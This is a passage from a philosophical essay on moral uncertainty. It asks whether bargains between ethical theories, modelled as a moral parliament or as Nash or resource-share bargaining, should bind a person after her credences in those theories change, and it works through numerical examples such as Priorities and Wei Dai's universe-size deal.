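# Renegotiating moral bargains when credences in ethical theories change over time

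## Ethical theories as parties to a bargain, and what a change of credence does to them

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about the facts that bear on a moral choice. Someone may know exactly how a farm treats its pigs and still not know whether their suffering matters morally. Philosophers describe such a person as having credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1, in ethical theories, and ask what she should do given those credences. Some philosophers treat the theories as parties to a bargain, each with influence in proportion to her credence in it. They mostly designed these models for a single decision. But her credences can change over time, and a bargain that once looked fair can then look lopsided.

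Newberry and Ord (2021) give an everyday case in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry for dinner. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence in a form of utilitarianism (the view that one should bring about as much welfare as possible) that counts only humans, 30% in a form that also counts pigs but gives clams negligible weight, 10% in a form that counts all animals, and 20% in an absolute rule against eating pork. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pie, even though theories with 60% of her credence forbid it. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Both methods ignore how much is at stake. On the human-centred theory, the choice affects only a little of Kira's pleasure,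 while on the others it may involve slaughtering an animal or breaking an absolute rule.

The best-known rival to bargaining, maximising expected choiceworthiness, does take stakes into account. Choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a theory recommends an option, and this approach picks the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighted by credence in each theory. The average requires a common scale across theories. A large part of bargaining's appeal is that it needs no such scale.

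The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* names Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden among those who hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about ordinary facts, not on her moral credences. Harman argues that if it did depend on her moral credences, ignorance of basic morality would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it does not. The usual reply is that people have to decide somehow, and nobody can simply look up the true principles. Everything below assumes that these philosophers are wrong. If they are right, a change in someone's moral credences does not change what she ought to do, and no moral bargain ever needs revising.

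### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) first made the bargaining idea public in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, which describes joint work with Toby Ord. Each ethical theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in numbers proportional to the theory's probability. Each delegate wants only what their theory recommends. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the morally uncertain person does what the parliament decides.

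Bostrom's example is someone with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. Under plain majority voting, the egoist delegates would win every vote. In the parliament, the utilitarian delegates can concede most issues in exchange for winning the few they care about most, so the person might donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live for herself.

Bostrom's proposal keeps a bloc with 90% of the delegates from ignoring the other 10% by misleading them all about the voting rule. The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They therefore expect that a party with a tenth of the seats can secure a 10% chance for its favourite option, which gives the majority a reason to offer it concessions. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so the person doesn't have to make her decisions by lottery.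 Newberry and Ord call the rule that the delegates believe in "proportional chances voting". They concede that real politicians would see through the deception, but imaginary delegates know only what the theory stipulates.

For Kira's dinner, Newberry and Ord imagine a hundred delegates in blocs of 40, 30, 10 and 20. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie, and ten object similarly to the clams. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, which Newberry and Ord think is the most plausible outcome. This is a judgement, because the example doesn't include enough numbers to derive a result. Bostrom himself called the parliament a metaphor and "a bit under-determined". That makes it hard to say what a change of credence would do, so two more exact models are better for that purpose.

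### Credence as an exponent

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply the standard bargaining problem from economics to ethical theories instead of people in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. The problem has a set of options (including lotteries over options), a choiceworthiness function for each theory, the agent's credences, and a disagreement point, which is what happens if the theories' delegates make no deal. A deal is an agreement between delegates about what the agent will do, now or later. Delegates consider only deals that leave none of them worse off than at the disagreement point.

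Usually many deals pass that test. To choose among them, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted form of a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. For two theories, the Nash bargaining solution is the option *a* that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁(a) and d₁ are the choiceworthiness of option a and of the disagreement point according to the first theory, and p₁ is the agent's credence in that theory. Each bracket is therefore a delegate's gain from the deal, and its exponent is that delegate's weight, or share of bargaining power.

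Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by ten multiplies the formula's product by a constant and leaves the winning option unchanged, which is why the method needs no common scale. Splitting a theory held at 40% into two identical copies held at 20% each also changes nothing, because the exponents add up to the same total. Since the formula multiplies the gains, an option that leaves one delegate with no gain scores zero however much the other gains, so the solution tends towards compromises.

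The disagreement point, meaning the outcome if bargaining fails, is hard to specify for ethical theories. There is a fact about what happens when a union and an employer fail to agree, but not when the parties are theories inside one person's head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates. One is the "anti-utopia" point, where each theory gets the worst available result by its own standards. Another is the "random dictator" point, a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the choice equals the agent's credence in it. A third comes from outside the bargain, such as doing nothing. They do not settle on one, and advise picking whichever gives sensible verdicts overall. The choice matters a lot, because a theory's delegate can hold out for more if it has little to lose from a breakdown.

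The 2019 version of "A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty" tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, partly because bargaining can give a different verdict when one treats two separate decisions as a single larger one. The published 2024 version calls neither approach clearly better.

### Credence as a share of resources

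A second kind of model treats each ethical theory as an owner of resources. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes a banker who plans to give away most of what she earns. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in a theory that favours helping future generations. Many people feel that she should split the money 60/40. Lloyd gets this result by giving each theory a share of her resources equal to her credence in it. The theories, which play the same role as delegates, may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other. In the banker's case they have nothing to trade, so each spends its own share on the cause it favours.

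This settles the disagreement point. If the delegates make no deal, each spends what it owns, so nobody has to choose a disagreement point based on the verdicts it yields. Lloyd also argues that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's candidates can give odd results. Suppose the health theory is averse to risk and the other theory is not. If the disagreement point is the random dictator lottery, the health delegate accepts a smaller share to escape the gamble, and gets about half the money instead of 60%. It is hard to see why a theory's attitude to gambles should cost it a tenth of a budget that involves no gamble.

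*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops the same idea and shows what a contract can add. Jane is giving away her savings. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. Without a contract, one delegate would spend half the money on fertility treatment and the other would spend half on contraception. The effects would cancel out, for a value of 0 to each delegate. Malaria nets do some good according to both theories. If both delegates give their halves to nets, each gets a value of 3, on the paper's numbers. That is a Pareto improvement (a change that is better by at least one theory and worse by none), so Jane should buy nets.

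Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among possible contracts using Nash's product with equal exponents, so credence affects the choice only through the shares. Lloyd's earlier paper uses a different rule, designed for theories whose rankings cannot be expressed as the kind of number Nash's formula requires. It considers only deals that leave no delegate worse off than no deal and that no alternative improves on for every delegate. From these it picks the deal whose lowest ranking by any delegate is as high as possible. When an option cannot be divided, such as pushing a man in front of a trolley, each delegate gets a lottery ticket instead of a share of money, with a chance of winning equal to the agent's credence in that delegate's theory.

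### One small bargain, before and after

A three-option example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt fits both kinds of model when it is restated in terms of money. A donor has $100 to divide as she likes among clinics, vaccinating livestock in poor villages, and an animal sanctuary. According to a human-centred theory, each dollar is worth 1 at the clinics, 0.7 on the livestock and 0 at the sanctuary. According to an animal-centred theory, it is worth 0 at the clinics, 0.7 on the livestock and 1 at the sanctuary.

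With a credence of 50% in each theory, each delegate in the resource-share model owns $50. If they make no deal, $50 goes to the clinics and $50 to the sanctuary, and each delegate scores 50. If they agree to spend everything on livestock vaccination, each scores 70. No other division gives a higher Nash product, so they agree to this one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula selects the same deal. With the anti-utopia point as the threat, both delegates start from 0, and the product for the vaccination deal is 70^0.5 × 70^0.5, or 70, compared with 50 for the even split between clinics and sanctuary.

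The donor's credence in the human-centred theory now rises to 90%. This is a credence shift, meaning a change over time in an agent's credences in ethical theories, and it alters each model's inputs differently. The human-centred delegate's score is listed first below.

| Model | No deal, at 50% | Deal, at 50% | No deal, at 90% | Deal, at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Nash, anti-utopia | 0 and 0 | $100 livestock (70 and 70) | 0 and 0 | $67 clinics, $33 livestock (90 and 23) |
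| Weighted Nash, random dictator | 50 and 50 | $100 livestock (70 and 70) | 90 and 10 | $84 clinics, $16 livestock (95 and 11) |
| Resource shares | 50 and 50 | $100 livestock (70 and 70) | 90 and 10 | $76 clinics, $24 livestock (93 and 17) |

In the first row, only the exponents change, from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. The anti-utopia point stays at zero because it depends on the options, not on the donor's beliefs, and a "do nothing" point would stay fixed for the same reason. The human-centred delegate does better because the formula now gives its gains more weight.

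In the second row, both the exponents and the disagreement point change. A random dictator now picks the clinics nine times in ten, so the human-centred delegate can expect 90 without a deal. Credence affects the bargain in two ways, through each delegate's voting strength and through what it can expect without a deal. The animal-centred delegate ends up barely above its no-deal score of 10.

In the third row, the exponents stay equal and the shift in credence changes how much each delegate owns. The human-centred delegate now owns $90 and its rival $10. The human-centred delegate would get 90 without a deal, so it would now reject the old vaccination deal, which is worth 70 to it. The two can still help each other a little, and they settle on the midpoint of the range of divisions acceptable to both. Lloyd's rule gives the same division.

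The models also differ in how far credence can shift before the bargain changes. With the anti-utopia point, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that the pure compromise holds for any credence between 30% and 70%. With resource shares and Nash's equal exponents, it holds only between 42% and 58%. A person whose credence rises from 50% to 65% would therefore keep the bargain under the first model and reopen it under the second. This difference comes from the choice of disagreement point and from where credence enters the formula, not from the ethics of clinics and livestock.

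### Changes of credence that one can foresee

The donor may know in advance that her credences are likely to change, perhaps because she plans to read a book on the moral status of animals. What change in her credences can she consistently expect from reading it?

A rule from probability theory limits the answer: a rational agent's present credence equals the average of the credences she expects to have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, trace versions of it to the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Brian Skyrms and the statistician Michael Goldstein, and derive it in one line. If T is a theory and y stands for the various things the agent might learn, then

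Σ p(T | y) × p(y) = p(T)

Each term on the left is the credence she would have in T after learning y, multiplied by the chance that she learns y. That product is the probability that T is true and she learns y. The terms together cover every way in which T could be true, so they sum to her credence in T today.

Suppose the donor has 50% credence in the human-centred theory. She thinks there is a 90% chance that she will find the book unconvincing if the theory is correct, and a 10% chance if it is mistaken. The overall chance that she finds it unconvincing is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. If she does, her credence in the theory rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 90%. If the book convinces her, her credence falls to 10%. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the average of her possible later credences is 50%, the same as her current credence.

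She can therefore be certain that her credence will change a lot without expecting it to rise or fall on average. If she thought it had a 70% chance of rising to 90% and a 30% chance of falling to 10%, her expected credence would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, so her credence should already be 66%.

The forecast need not be symmetrical. In an example from Metodiev and colleagues, an analyst is 84% confident in one of two statistical hypotheses. The next observation has about an 80% chance of raising her confidence to 90% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 60%, so her expected confidence is still 84%.

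This derivation of the rule assumes that the agent will update on what she learns by the ordinary rules of probability, which is an assumption about her future self as well as her present one. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) supports the rule in other ways, by appeal to coherence over time and to the value of information, alongside an older argument from expected accuracy.

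Renegotiating can lower both delegates' average scores even if the donor's average credence stays the same. Suppose the donor strikes her deal today, at 50%, but pays out next month, after she has read the book. If the vaccination deal stands, each delegate scores 70 however the book changes her credence. If the delegates start again next month, each does well in one case and badly in the other. On the anti-utopia version, each gets 90 or 23, which averages about 57 by the donor's own forecast. The other two versions give averages of about 53 and 55. Today, then, both delegates can expect to do better if the deal is going to hold. Next month, one of them will be able to get more than about 90 by abandoning it, while the other will have strong reason to insist on it.

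The moral parliament has no rule for what happens to a bargain when credences change. Newberry and Ord avoid the question of when to hold new "moral elections" by supposing that the parliament appears mid-session whenever a decision comes up, with its seats already filled. They also consider convening it only once, to settle every choice of a lifetime, but set that aside as impractical. In their closing discussion, they say a usable version would have to settle when "decisions may be overturned" and when to repeal policies, but they leave both questions open. A person whose credences have changed since she last bargained will soon have to answer them. She has the money in hand, and her two delegates disagree about whether the deal she made under her old credences still binds her.

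## Bargaining afresh at every decision

The simplest answer is that earlier bargains do not bind a person, and her present credences settle each choice she faces. The donor whose credence in the human-centred theory has risen to 90% sets aside the vaccination deal she made at 50% and bargains again. If her credence drops back to 50% before she pays, she goes back to spending everything on livestock.

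One advantage of bargaining afresh is that the agent needs to know only her options, how each theory rates them, and her current credences. She doesn't need to remember earlier deals, because they don't affect what she ought to do. Bargains that span several decisions require much more information. Lloyd, who favours such bargains, concedes that the delegates must then compare outcomes that specify what happens in the current choice and in every other choice she expects to face.

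The view also keeps her past opinions from overriding her present ones. Suppose that at twenty she was almost sure of a strict religious ethic, and its delegate secured control of her spending at fifty. By fifty she gives that ethic a credence of 2%. It would be strange if the ethic still directed most of her money. Lloyd also objects to the "dead hand" of past credences, although he doesn't conclude that earlier choices stop mattering.

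A similar thought appears in debates about money pumps, series of trades that someone accepts one by one but that together leave her worse off. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues in an online discussion that people should disregard options they could have chosen earlier but no longer can. He isn't writing about moral bargains, but the principle easily extends to them, so an old deal would matter only if it had changed what someone can still do.

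### What a person can decide now

The most developed support comes from an account of what a person's options are. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that they are only the decisions she can make at that moment. (His argument concerns rational choice in general, not moral credences, whose relevance he denies.)

Hedden imagines a hiker, Jane, who reaches a fast-flowing creek. She could wade across, and that would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can, so it would not be irrational for her to turn back. Hedden concludes that an option must be something a person can do and believes she can do. He adds that two people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options, since otherwise neither could work out what she ought to do. In his view, only decisions, such as Jane's decision to try to cross, meet all three conditions.

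This affects plans with more than one step. In a case that Hedden adapts from earlier work, a professor is invited to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be best, and accepting without writing it would be worst. The professor believes that after accepting he would put off the work forever. Hedden argues that he should decline, even though he is able to accept and then write the article, because he can only decide what to do now and he expects that he wouldn't write it later.

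Philosophers dispute the condition about beliefs and desires. *Options must be external* (2020) argues that if options had to be both within a person's power and fixed by her mental state, nobody would have any, because an outside force could always be waiting to block a decision. Hedden anticipates such cases in his thesis and answers that rationality makes no demands on a person whom such a force is about to stop. The dispute makes little difference to moral bargains, because both sides agree that an option must be something the person can do.

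### Priorities

Lloyd's case Priorities, which he devised to show what delegates gain from contracts about the future, also shows what bargaining afresh costs. At time 1 an agent has 100 units of a resource and must spend them immediately on D or E. At time 2 she receives another 100 units, which she can spend on E or F. If d, e and f are the total amounts she spends on each good over both periods, the two theories value the result as follows:

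Theory 1: 10d + 2e + f

Theory 2: d + 2e + 10f

Theory 1 values D most and theory 2 values F most, while E is a modest good that both value equally. The agent has 50% credence in each theory, and for now her credences don't change.

If the delegates discuss only the first purchase, they have nothing to trade. Theory 1 prefers D and theory 2 prefers E, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. Each spends its own half of the budget, and the agent buys 50 D and 50 E. At time 2, theory 1 prefers E and theory 2 prefers F, so she buys 50 of each. In total, she buys 50 D, 100 E and 50 F. Theory 1 values this at 500 + 200 + 50 = 750, and theory 2 gives it the same total.

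She could instead have bought 100 D and then 100 F, which each theory values at 1,100. Theory 2's delegate would lose 50 at time 1, because theory 2 values D at one less per unit than E, and would gain 400 at time 2. Theory 1's delegate would gain 400 at time 1 and lose 50 at time 2. Both would gain 350 overall, but a parliament that forms anew for each choice cannot make this exchange.

Changing the bargaining model doesn't prevent the loss, which comes from negotiating over one purchase at a time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, with either the anti-utopia or the random dictator point, gives the same scores in each period as dividing the money in proportion to credence.

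Suppose that by time 2 the agent's credence in theory 1 has risen to 90%. She has already bought 50 D and 50 E. Bargaining afresh, she spends her new money on 90 E and 10 F, for a total of 50 D, 140 E and 10 F. This total is worth 500 + 280 + 10 = 790 according to theory 1 and 50 + 280 + 100 = 430 according to theory 2.

Theory 2 predictably does worse after losing most of its influence. But theory 1 also ends up well short of the 1,100 that the swap would have given it, even though it now has nine-tenths of the agent's credence. If p is the agent's credence in theory 1 at time 2, bargaining afresh gives theory 1 a total of 700 + 100p and theory 2 a total of 1,150 − 800p. Theory 1 therefore never gets more than 800, whatever the value of p, and theory 2 gets more than 1,100 only if p is below about 6%.

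### Narrow decisions and broad ones

Newberry and Ord acknowledge this problem in the moral parliament. If the parliament treats narrow decisions separately, the agent may make a sequence of choices that every theory ranks below another sequence open to her. Credence alone fixes the number of delegates for each theory, so a vote on a single issue does not reflect that one theory may have little at stake today and a great deal tomorrow. The parliament needs this rule, though, because it prevents fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence determines the decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory.

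Narrow votes can also cycle. Suppose someone divides her credence equally among three theories. The first ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If she starts with B and votes afresh on each offer, she will exchange B for A, then A for C, then C for B, without any change in her credences. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, but they think that almost any method that avoids fanaticism will have it.

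The more decisions she bundles together, the smaller both problems become, because delegates can concede where they have little at stake and hold firm where they have a lot. The problems disappear only if a single decision covers everything she will ever do, which Newberry and Ord set aside as impractical. Such a decision would also base the rest of her life on the credences she has on one day, unless the delegates bargained over a plan that covered every way those credences might change.

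Kaczmarek and colleagues look for a principled stopping point between these extremes. They start from a case of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's in which Jenny chooses whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in a common-sense theory. According to total utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. On the common-sense theory, killing the one is much worse than letting two die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk.

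If Jenny treats the choices separately, Nash's solution to each is a fifty-fifty lottery. Any of the four combinations could then turn out to be permissible, including killing the one and giving to the homeless, in which each theory loses on the issue that matters most to it. If she treats them as one choice, the solution is to let two die and fund work to prevent extinction, so each theory wins on its main issue.

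Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any rule for bundling less than a whole life's decisions looks arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer with a view they take from Hedden's work and call decisionism, on which a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Almost anyone can decide on both of Jenny's choices together, so the delegates should bargain over the pair. Nobody can decide today on a complete plan for the rest of her life, except perhaps someone who knows that she is about to die. They leave open exactly what being able to decide involves, so decisionism doesn't settle exactly how much to bundle, but it does give a reason to stop short of a whole life.

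### Plans that the agent can reopen

Decisionism seems to rescue the swap in Priorities. The plan "all D now, all F later" is no harder to grasp than Jenny's pair of choices. If the agent decides on it at time 1 and carries it out, each theory gets its 1,100.

Jenny can settle both of her questions at once, but in Priorities the second 100 units arrive later. At time 2 the agent must decide how to divide the new money between E and F. If she bargains over this decision afresh, she buys 50 of each, even if her credences haven't changed. Theory 2's delegate has then given up E at time 1 and received nothing for it.

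| What the agent does | Total purchases | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the joint plan | 100 D, 100 F | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Bargains afresh throughout; credence in theory 1 stays at 50% | 50 D, 100 E, 50 F | 750 | 750 |
| Bargains afresh throughout; credence rises to 90% | 50 D, 140 E, 10 F | 790 | 430 |
| Starts the plan, then reopens it at 50% | 100 D, 50 E, 50 F | 1,150 | 700 |
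| Starts the plan, then reopens it at 90% | 100 D, 90 E, 10 F | 1,190 | 380 |

Starting the plan and then reopening it leaves theory 2 with 50 less than having no plan at all, whatever her later credence. A delegate who foresaw the reopening would therefore not agree to the plan.

Hedden's account of options gives the same result. He discusses a view of Michael Bratman's on which nobody can decide to do something if she believes that she wouldn't follow through. An agent who knows that she bargains afresh at every decision also knows that she will not spend all her later money on F. She therefore cannot decide on the two-step plan, just as the professor cannot decide to accept the invitation and write the article. She can choose only between D and E, which again leaves her with 750. On a rival account in *What Are Our Options?*, a person's options are the actions, or sets of actions, that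 she can secure at the time. That account seems to help her no more, since nothing she does at time 1 secures the purchase of F.

Decisionism thus recovers the lost gains for people who treat a decision as settled once they have made it, which the strict form of the view forbids. A defender could accept the loss. Hedden argues that rationality constrains only the decisions a person can make at a given moment, not sequences of them. On his account, the agent who ends with 750 for each theory may have decided correctly both times. That may clear her of irrationality, but it gives little reason to adopt the method. Someone choosing how to handle her moral uncertainty can reasonably consider each method's long-term results, and this one predictably gives every theory less than it could have had.

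A milder version lets a plan stand until the agent's credences change. Suppose she has 50% credence in each theory at time 1, and thinks that any change is equally likely to take her credence in theory 1 to 90% or to 10%. If she starts the plan and then reopens it, theory 2 gets 380 after a move to 90% and 1,020 after a move to 10%, an average of 700. Theory 1 gets 1,190 or 1,110, an average of 1,150. If the chance of a change is 50%, she expects the plan to give theory 1 1,125 and theory 2 900. Both figures exceed the 750 she would expect from bargaining afresh throughout. The plan is worse for theory 2 than bargaining afresh only when the chance of a change exceeds 87.5%.

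This recovers much of what the strict version loses, but it recovers least when credences are most likely to change. It also puts more of the risk on theory 2. Theory 1 receives its benefit at time 1 and never falls below 1,100, while theory 2 has to wait for its benefit and may not get it. Theory 2's delegate could reasonably ask for some E at time 1 as compensation.

The agent can protect the whole gain if she can bind herself, for example by signing a contract at time 1 that commits her later money to F. Decisionism allows this because signing is a decision she can make at time 1, and each theory then gets 1,100 even if her credence in theory 1 rises to 90%. But if it does rise, she has to spend all 100 units on F at time 2 while nearly sure of a theory on which E is twice as good. Her old credences then determine how she spends her new money, which bargaining afresh was supposed to prevent.

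## Keeping the deal that was struck

Someone who holds the opposite view accepts that consequence. Once the agent adopts a deal, it binds her until she has carried out both halves, however her credences change in between. New credences affect only the choices that no deal covers. In Priorities, she buys 100 D at time 1 and 100 F at time 2, even if her credence in theory 1 has risen to 90% by then.

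According to theory 1, the second purchase is a poor one. If the agent bargained afresh at time 2, she would buy 90 E and 10 F, which are worth 190 on theory 1, while the 100 F she buys under the deal are worth only 100. Keeping the deal at time 2 is therefore 90 worse on theory 1. But because of the deal, she bought 100 D at time 1 instead of 50 D and 50 E, which is worth 1,000 on theory 1 instead of 600. Over both purchases, keeping the deal is 310 better on theory 1 than bargaining afresh each time. Even if she became certain of theory 1, keeping the deal would be 300 better.

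The other half of the case concerns the bargaining at time 1. Theory 2's delegate makes its concession first, and if it expects the agent to reopen the deal later, it will ask for more in return or refuse. A binding deal removes that worry. This protection matters most when the agent has come to doubt Theory 2, because she is then least inclined to deliver what was promised.

Priorities makes this view look slightly better than it should, because theory 1 assigns slight positive value to what the deal makes it fund. Suppose instead that theory 1 counts each unit of F as a harm worth −5. With resource shares and Nash's equal exponents, the delegates would still make a deal at 50% credence. The agent would buy 100 D, about 82 F and 18 E, which is worth 626 by theory 1's lights, compared with 450 without a deal. If her credence in theory 1 then rises to 90%, keeping the deal still yields 626,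 but an agent who had never made deals would have ended with 730. The deal was a good bet for theory 1, since without it a fall to 10% would have left only 170. Someone who thinks that deals bind has to say that she should keep this one even though theory 1 lost the bet.

### A deal about the size of the universe

In October 2014, Wei Dai, who writes online about ethics and decision theory, posed a puzzle that shows how much a person's actions can differ from what her credences support when she keeps a deal. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but the best estimate now is a finite amount, on the order of 10^120 operations. Dai imagines two people who, while the question was still open, gave a 50% chance to the smaller figure and a 50% chance to at least 3^^^3 operations, a number too large to write out in ordinary notation.

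Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who discounts the future heavily. They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve his entire wealth of $1 million, and if it turns out to be large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom expects to lose $450,000. He should still accept if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe as in the small one, and he believes it does vastly more. Eve accepts because she expects to get richer.

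Dai then treats Tom and Eve as delegates in one person's moral parliament, where they can trade votes. Some delegates care a lot about "astronomical waste", the value lost when resources that could support enormous numbers of good lives go unused. While the size of the universe was uncertain, they would have traded their votes in a small universe for votes in a large one. The universe now looks small, so if Dai's parliament had existed then, delegates who care little about astronomical waste would now control it. Yet Dai reports that he still cares about such waste.

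The only beliefs that change in this story are about physics, so everyone's credences in ethical theories stay the same. Even so, total utilitarianism could have half of a person's credence and almost none of her votes. If her delegates really made the deal, the view that deals bind implies that it should have that few.

One of Dai's readers argued that a parliament should not hand over resources unconditionally and should make deals that respond to later discoveries. But Tom and Eve's deal already responds to a discovery, and both sides want its harsh terms in the small universe because Tom's side accepts them in exchange for something it values more. Another reader doubted that both sides could keep their promises. A person who learned that the universe was vast might be unable to make the huge personal sacrifices the deal then required, because people who give up too much stop functioning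 well. That limits the size of the deal but doesn't remove the puzzle, since smaller promises would still shift control.

The same reader thought the deal was unnecessary, because a philanthropist who splits her money between present and future causes should already give more to the future if she learns that it is larger. That is plausible if stakes affect her decision directly. In a parliament they don't, because credence alone sets the number of seats, and a theory can gain influence where it has most at stake only by trading.

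Dai agreed that the puzzle had made him more sceptical of the moral parliament, but he pointed out that banning trade also has a drawback. Without trade, a person can end up choosing option B even though every theory she takes seriously ranks option A at least as high, as happens in Priorities.

*Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* (richard_ngo, 2019) asked for fuller treatments of the model. In response, Dai called his puzzle "a central open problem" and was surprised that philosophers had written so little about it. John Maxwell suggested in the same thread that all the delegates might share one discount rate, or that there might be separate delegates for each combination of altruism or egoism with a high or low rate. He suspected that similar problems would come up in another form, and they would, because a patient egoist and a patient altruist can still disagree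 about how much a larger universe matters. Dai raised the puzzle again in the comments on *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), and Lloyd replied that an agent should honour only the deals her delegates would have made on her present evidence.

### Deals made and deals merely imagined

Dai never made this deal. He says that either his parliament wasn't sitting at the time or its delegates weren't clever enough to think of it. He asked whether he should act as if they had made it. He had in mind updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before she learned what she now knows. His later post *Beyond Astronomical Waste* suggests that a total utilitarian might find it rational to behave as if the deal "was actually made", but adds that the utilitarian may not accept the argument.

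Someone who holds that deals bind can also deny that an agent is bound by a deal she only would have made. Suppose the agent in Priorities never thought of the swap and bought 50 D and 50 E at time 1. If the deal she would have made bound her, she would now have to buy 100 F. Theory 1 would end with 700, less than the 750 it gets with no deal, because it would take the loss from the F purchase without the gain from the extra D, which the agent never bought. The argument that theory 1 has already benefited therefore does not apply.

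Lloyd accepts a similar verdict. If the delegates' contract calls for 100 D at time 1 and the agent wrongly buys something else, he holds that she should still buy 100 F at time 2. He reasons that theory 1's delegate bargained for the right to determine what was appropriate at time 1, and got it, since the agent can be reproached for not complying. But theory 1's score depends only on how much D, E and F the agent buys, so a delegate who cares only about that score would hardly regard the right to reproach her as a gain from the deal.

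The deal an agent would have made also depends on when the delegates meet and what they know at the time. One extension of Dai's reasoning has the delegates bargain before they know how influential the person will be. A clerk's conduct matters as much as a prime minister's to a theory concerned only with whether each individual does wrong, but the prime minister's matters far more to a theory that adds up consequences. If influence follows a certain lopsided distribution, the least influential 75% of people account for 75% of what matters to the first theory but only about 38% of what matters to the second. The delegates might therefore agree that ordinary people will follow the first theory and leaders the second. A clerk and a prime minister with identical credences would then have to follow different theories because of a bargain neither has heard of.

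The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because every deal between delegates is imaginary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical". A deal presumably counts as made only if the agent herself has worked out the terms and settled on them, or has begun to carry them out. Carrying out the first half gives the clearest reason to complete the second, because by then one theory has gained from the deal and another has lost. An agent who has only settled on a plan has less reason to stick to it, and one who never considered the plan has even less.

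### The dead hand and the latecomer

Lloyd's objection to the "dead hand" of past credences is easy to resist in Priorities, because theory 1 is the one that gained from the deal. It is harder to resist in his own example, in which one theory's delegate gives something up in return for a later favour, and the agent then moves much of her credence from that theory to a third one.

Suppose that by time 2 the agent has 90% credence in a theory that values only E. This theory had no delegate at time 1, so no one agreed to the deal on its behalf. Under the deal, she bought 100 D at time 1, and if she keeps it she will buy 100 F at time 2, so she will never buy any E. If she had bargained afresh both times, she would have bought 50 E at time 1 and at least another 90 at time 2.

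A defender of keeping the old deal might compare the new delegate to an heir who inherits a mortgaged house, since the delegate controls only what is left of the budget after its debts. But an heir can usually turn down the inheritance, and a mortgage is owed to a lender who provided money. Whether the agent's old deal creates the same kind of debt depends on whether she owes it to anyone.

### Whether anyone is wronged

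Between people, breaking a deal usually wrongs someone. Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, asks why a person should ever compromise over policy when she could get her own way. In his example, Betty thinks Adele's policy is mistaken but will go along with it, so Adele has no practical need to compromise. Kappel argues that Adele can still have moral reasons to do so, and he lists inclusion, respect, reciprocity and civic friendship among the concerns that could supply them.

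Few of these reasons apply when the bargain is between theories in one person's head. If Adele broke an agreement with Betty, she would treat Betty with disrespect and might upset plans Betty had made in reliance on it. Theory 2 has no plans and cannot feel slighted. Kaczmarek and colleagues similarly distinguish people who hold different moral views from the "imaginary representatives" of theories. Theory 2 may well imply that breaking the deal will harm someone, such as the animals the money would have helped. But it would imply that withholding the money harms them even if there had been no deal, and the agent has already taken this into account in giving theory 2 a credence of 10%.

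Her earlier self is a more plausible recipient of the promise, since she was a real person who made the plan and counted on its completion. But the recipient of a promise can usually waive it, and by time 2 the only person who could waive this one is the agent who wants to break it. People who want to bind a later self tend to involve someone else, as in Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman who asks his wife to hold him to the ideals of his youth. If the donor has told the animal sanctuary to expect her money, she has made an ordinary promise to its staff. Most ethical theories, probably including the one she now favours, give her a reason to keep that promise, but the reason comes from what she told the staff, not from the bargain between her delegates.

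Kappel sets aside practical reasons for compromise, such as the wish to go on working together. Those reasons carry over best to bargains within a single agent. An agent who breaks her deals will find it hard to make new ones, because her delegates can predict what she will do. How much this matters depends on how many deals she has left to make.

### Binding up to a point

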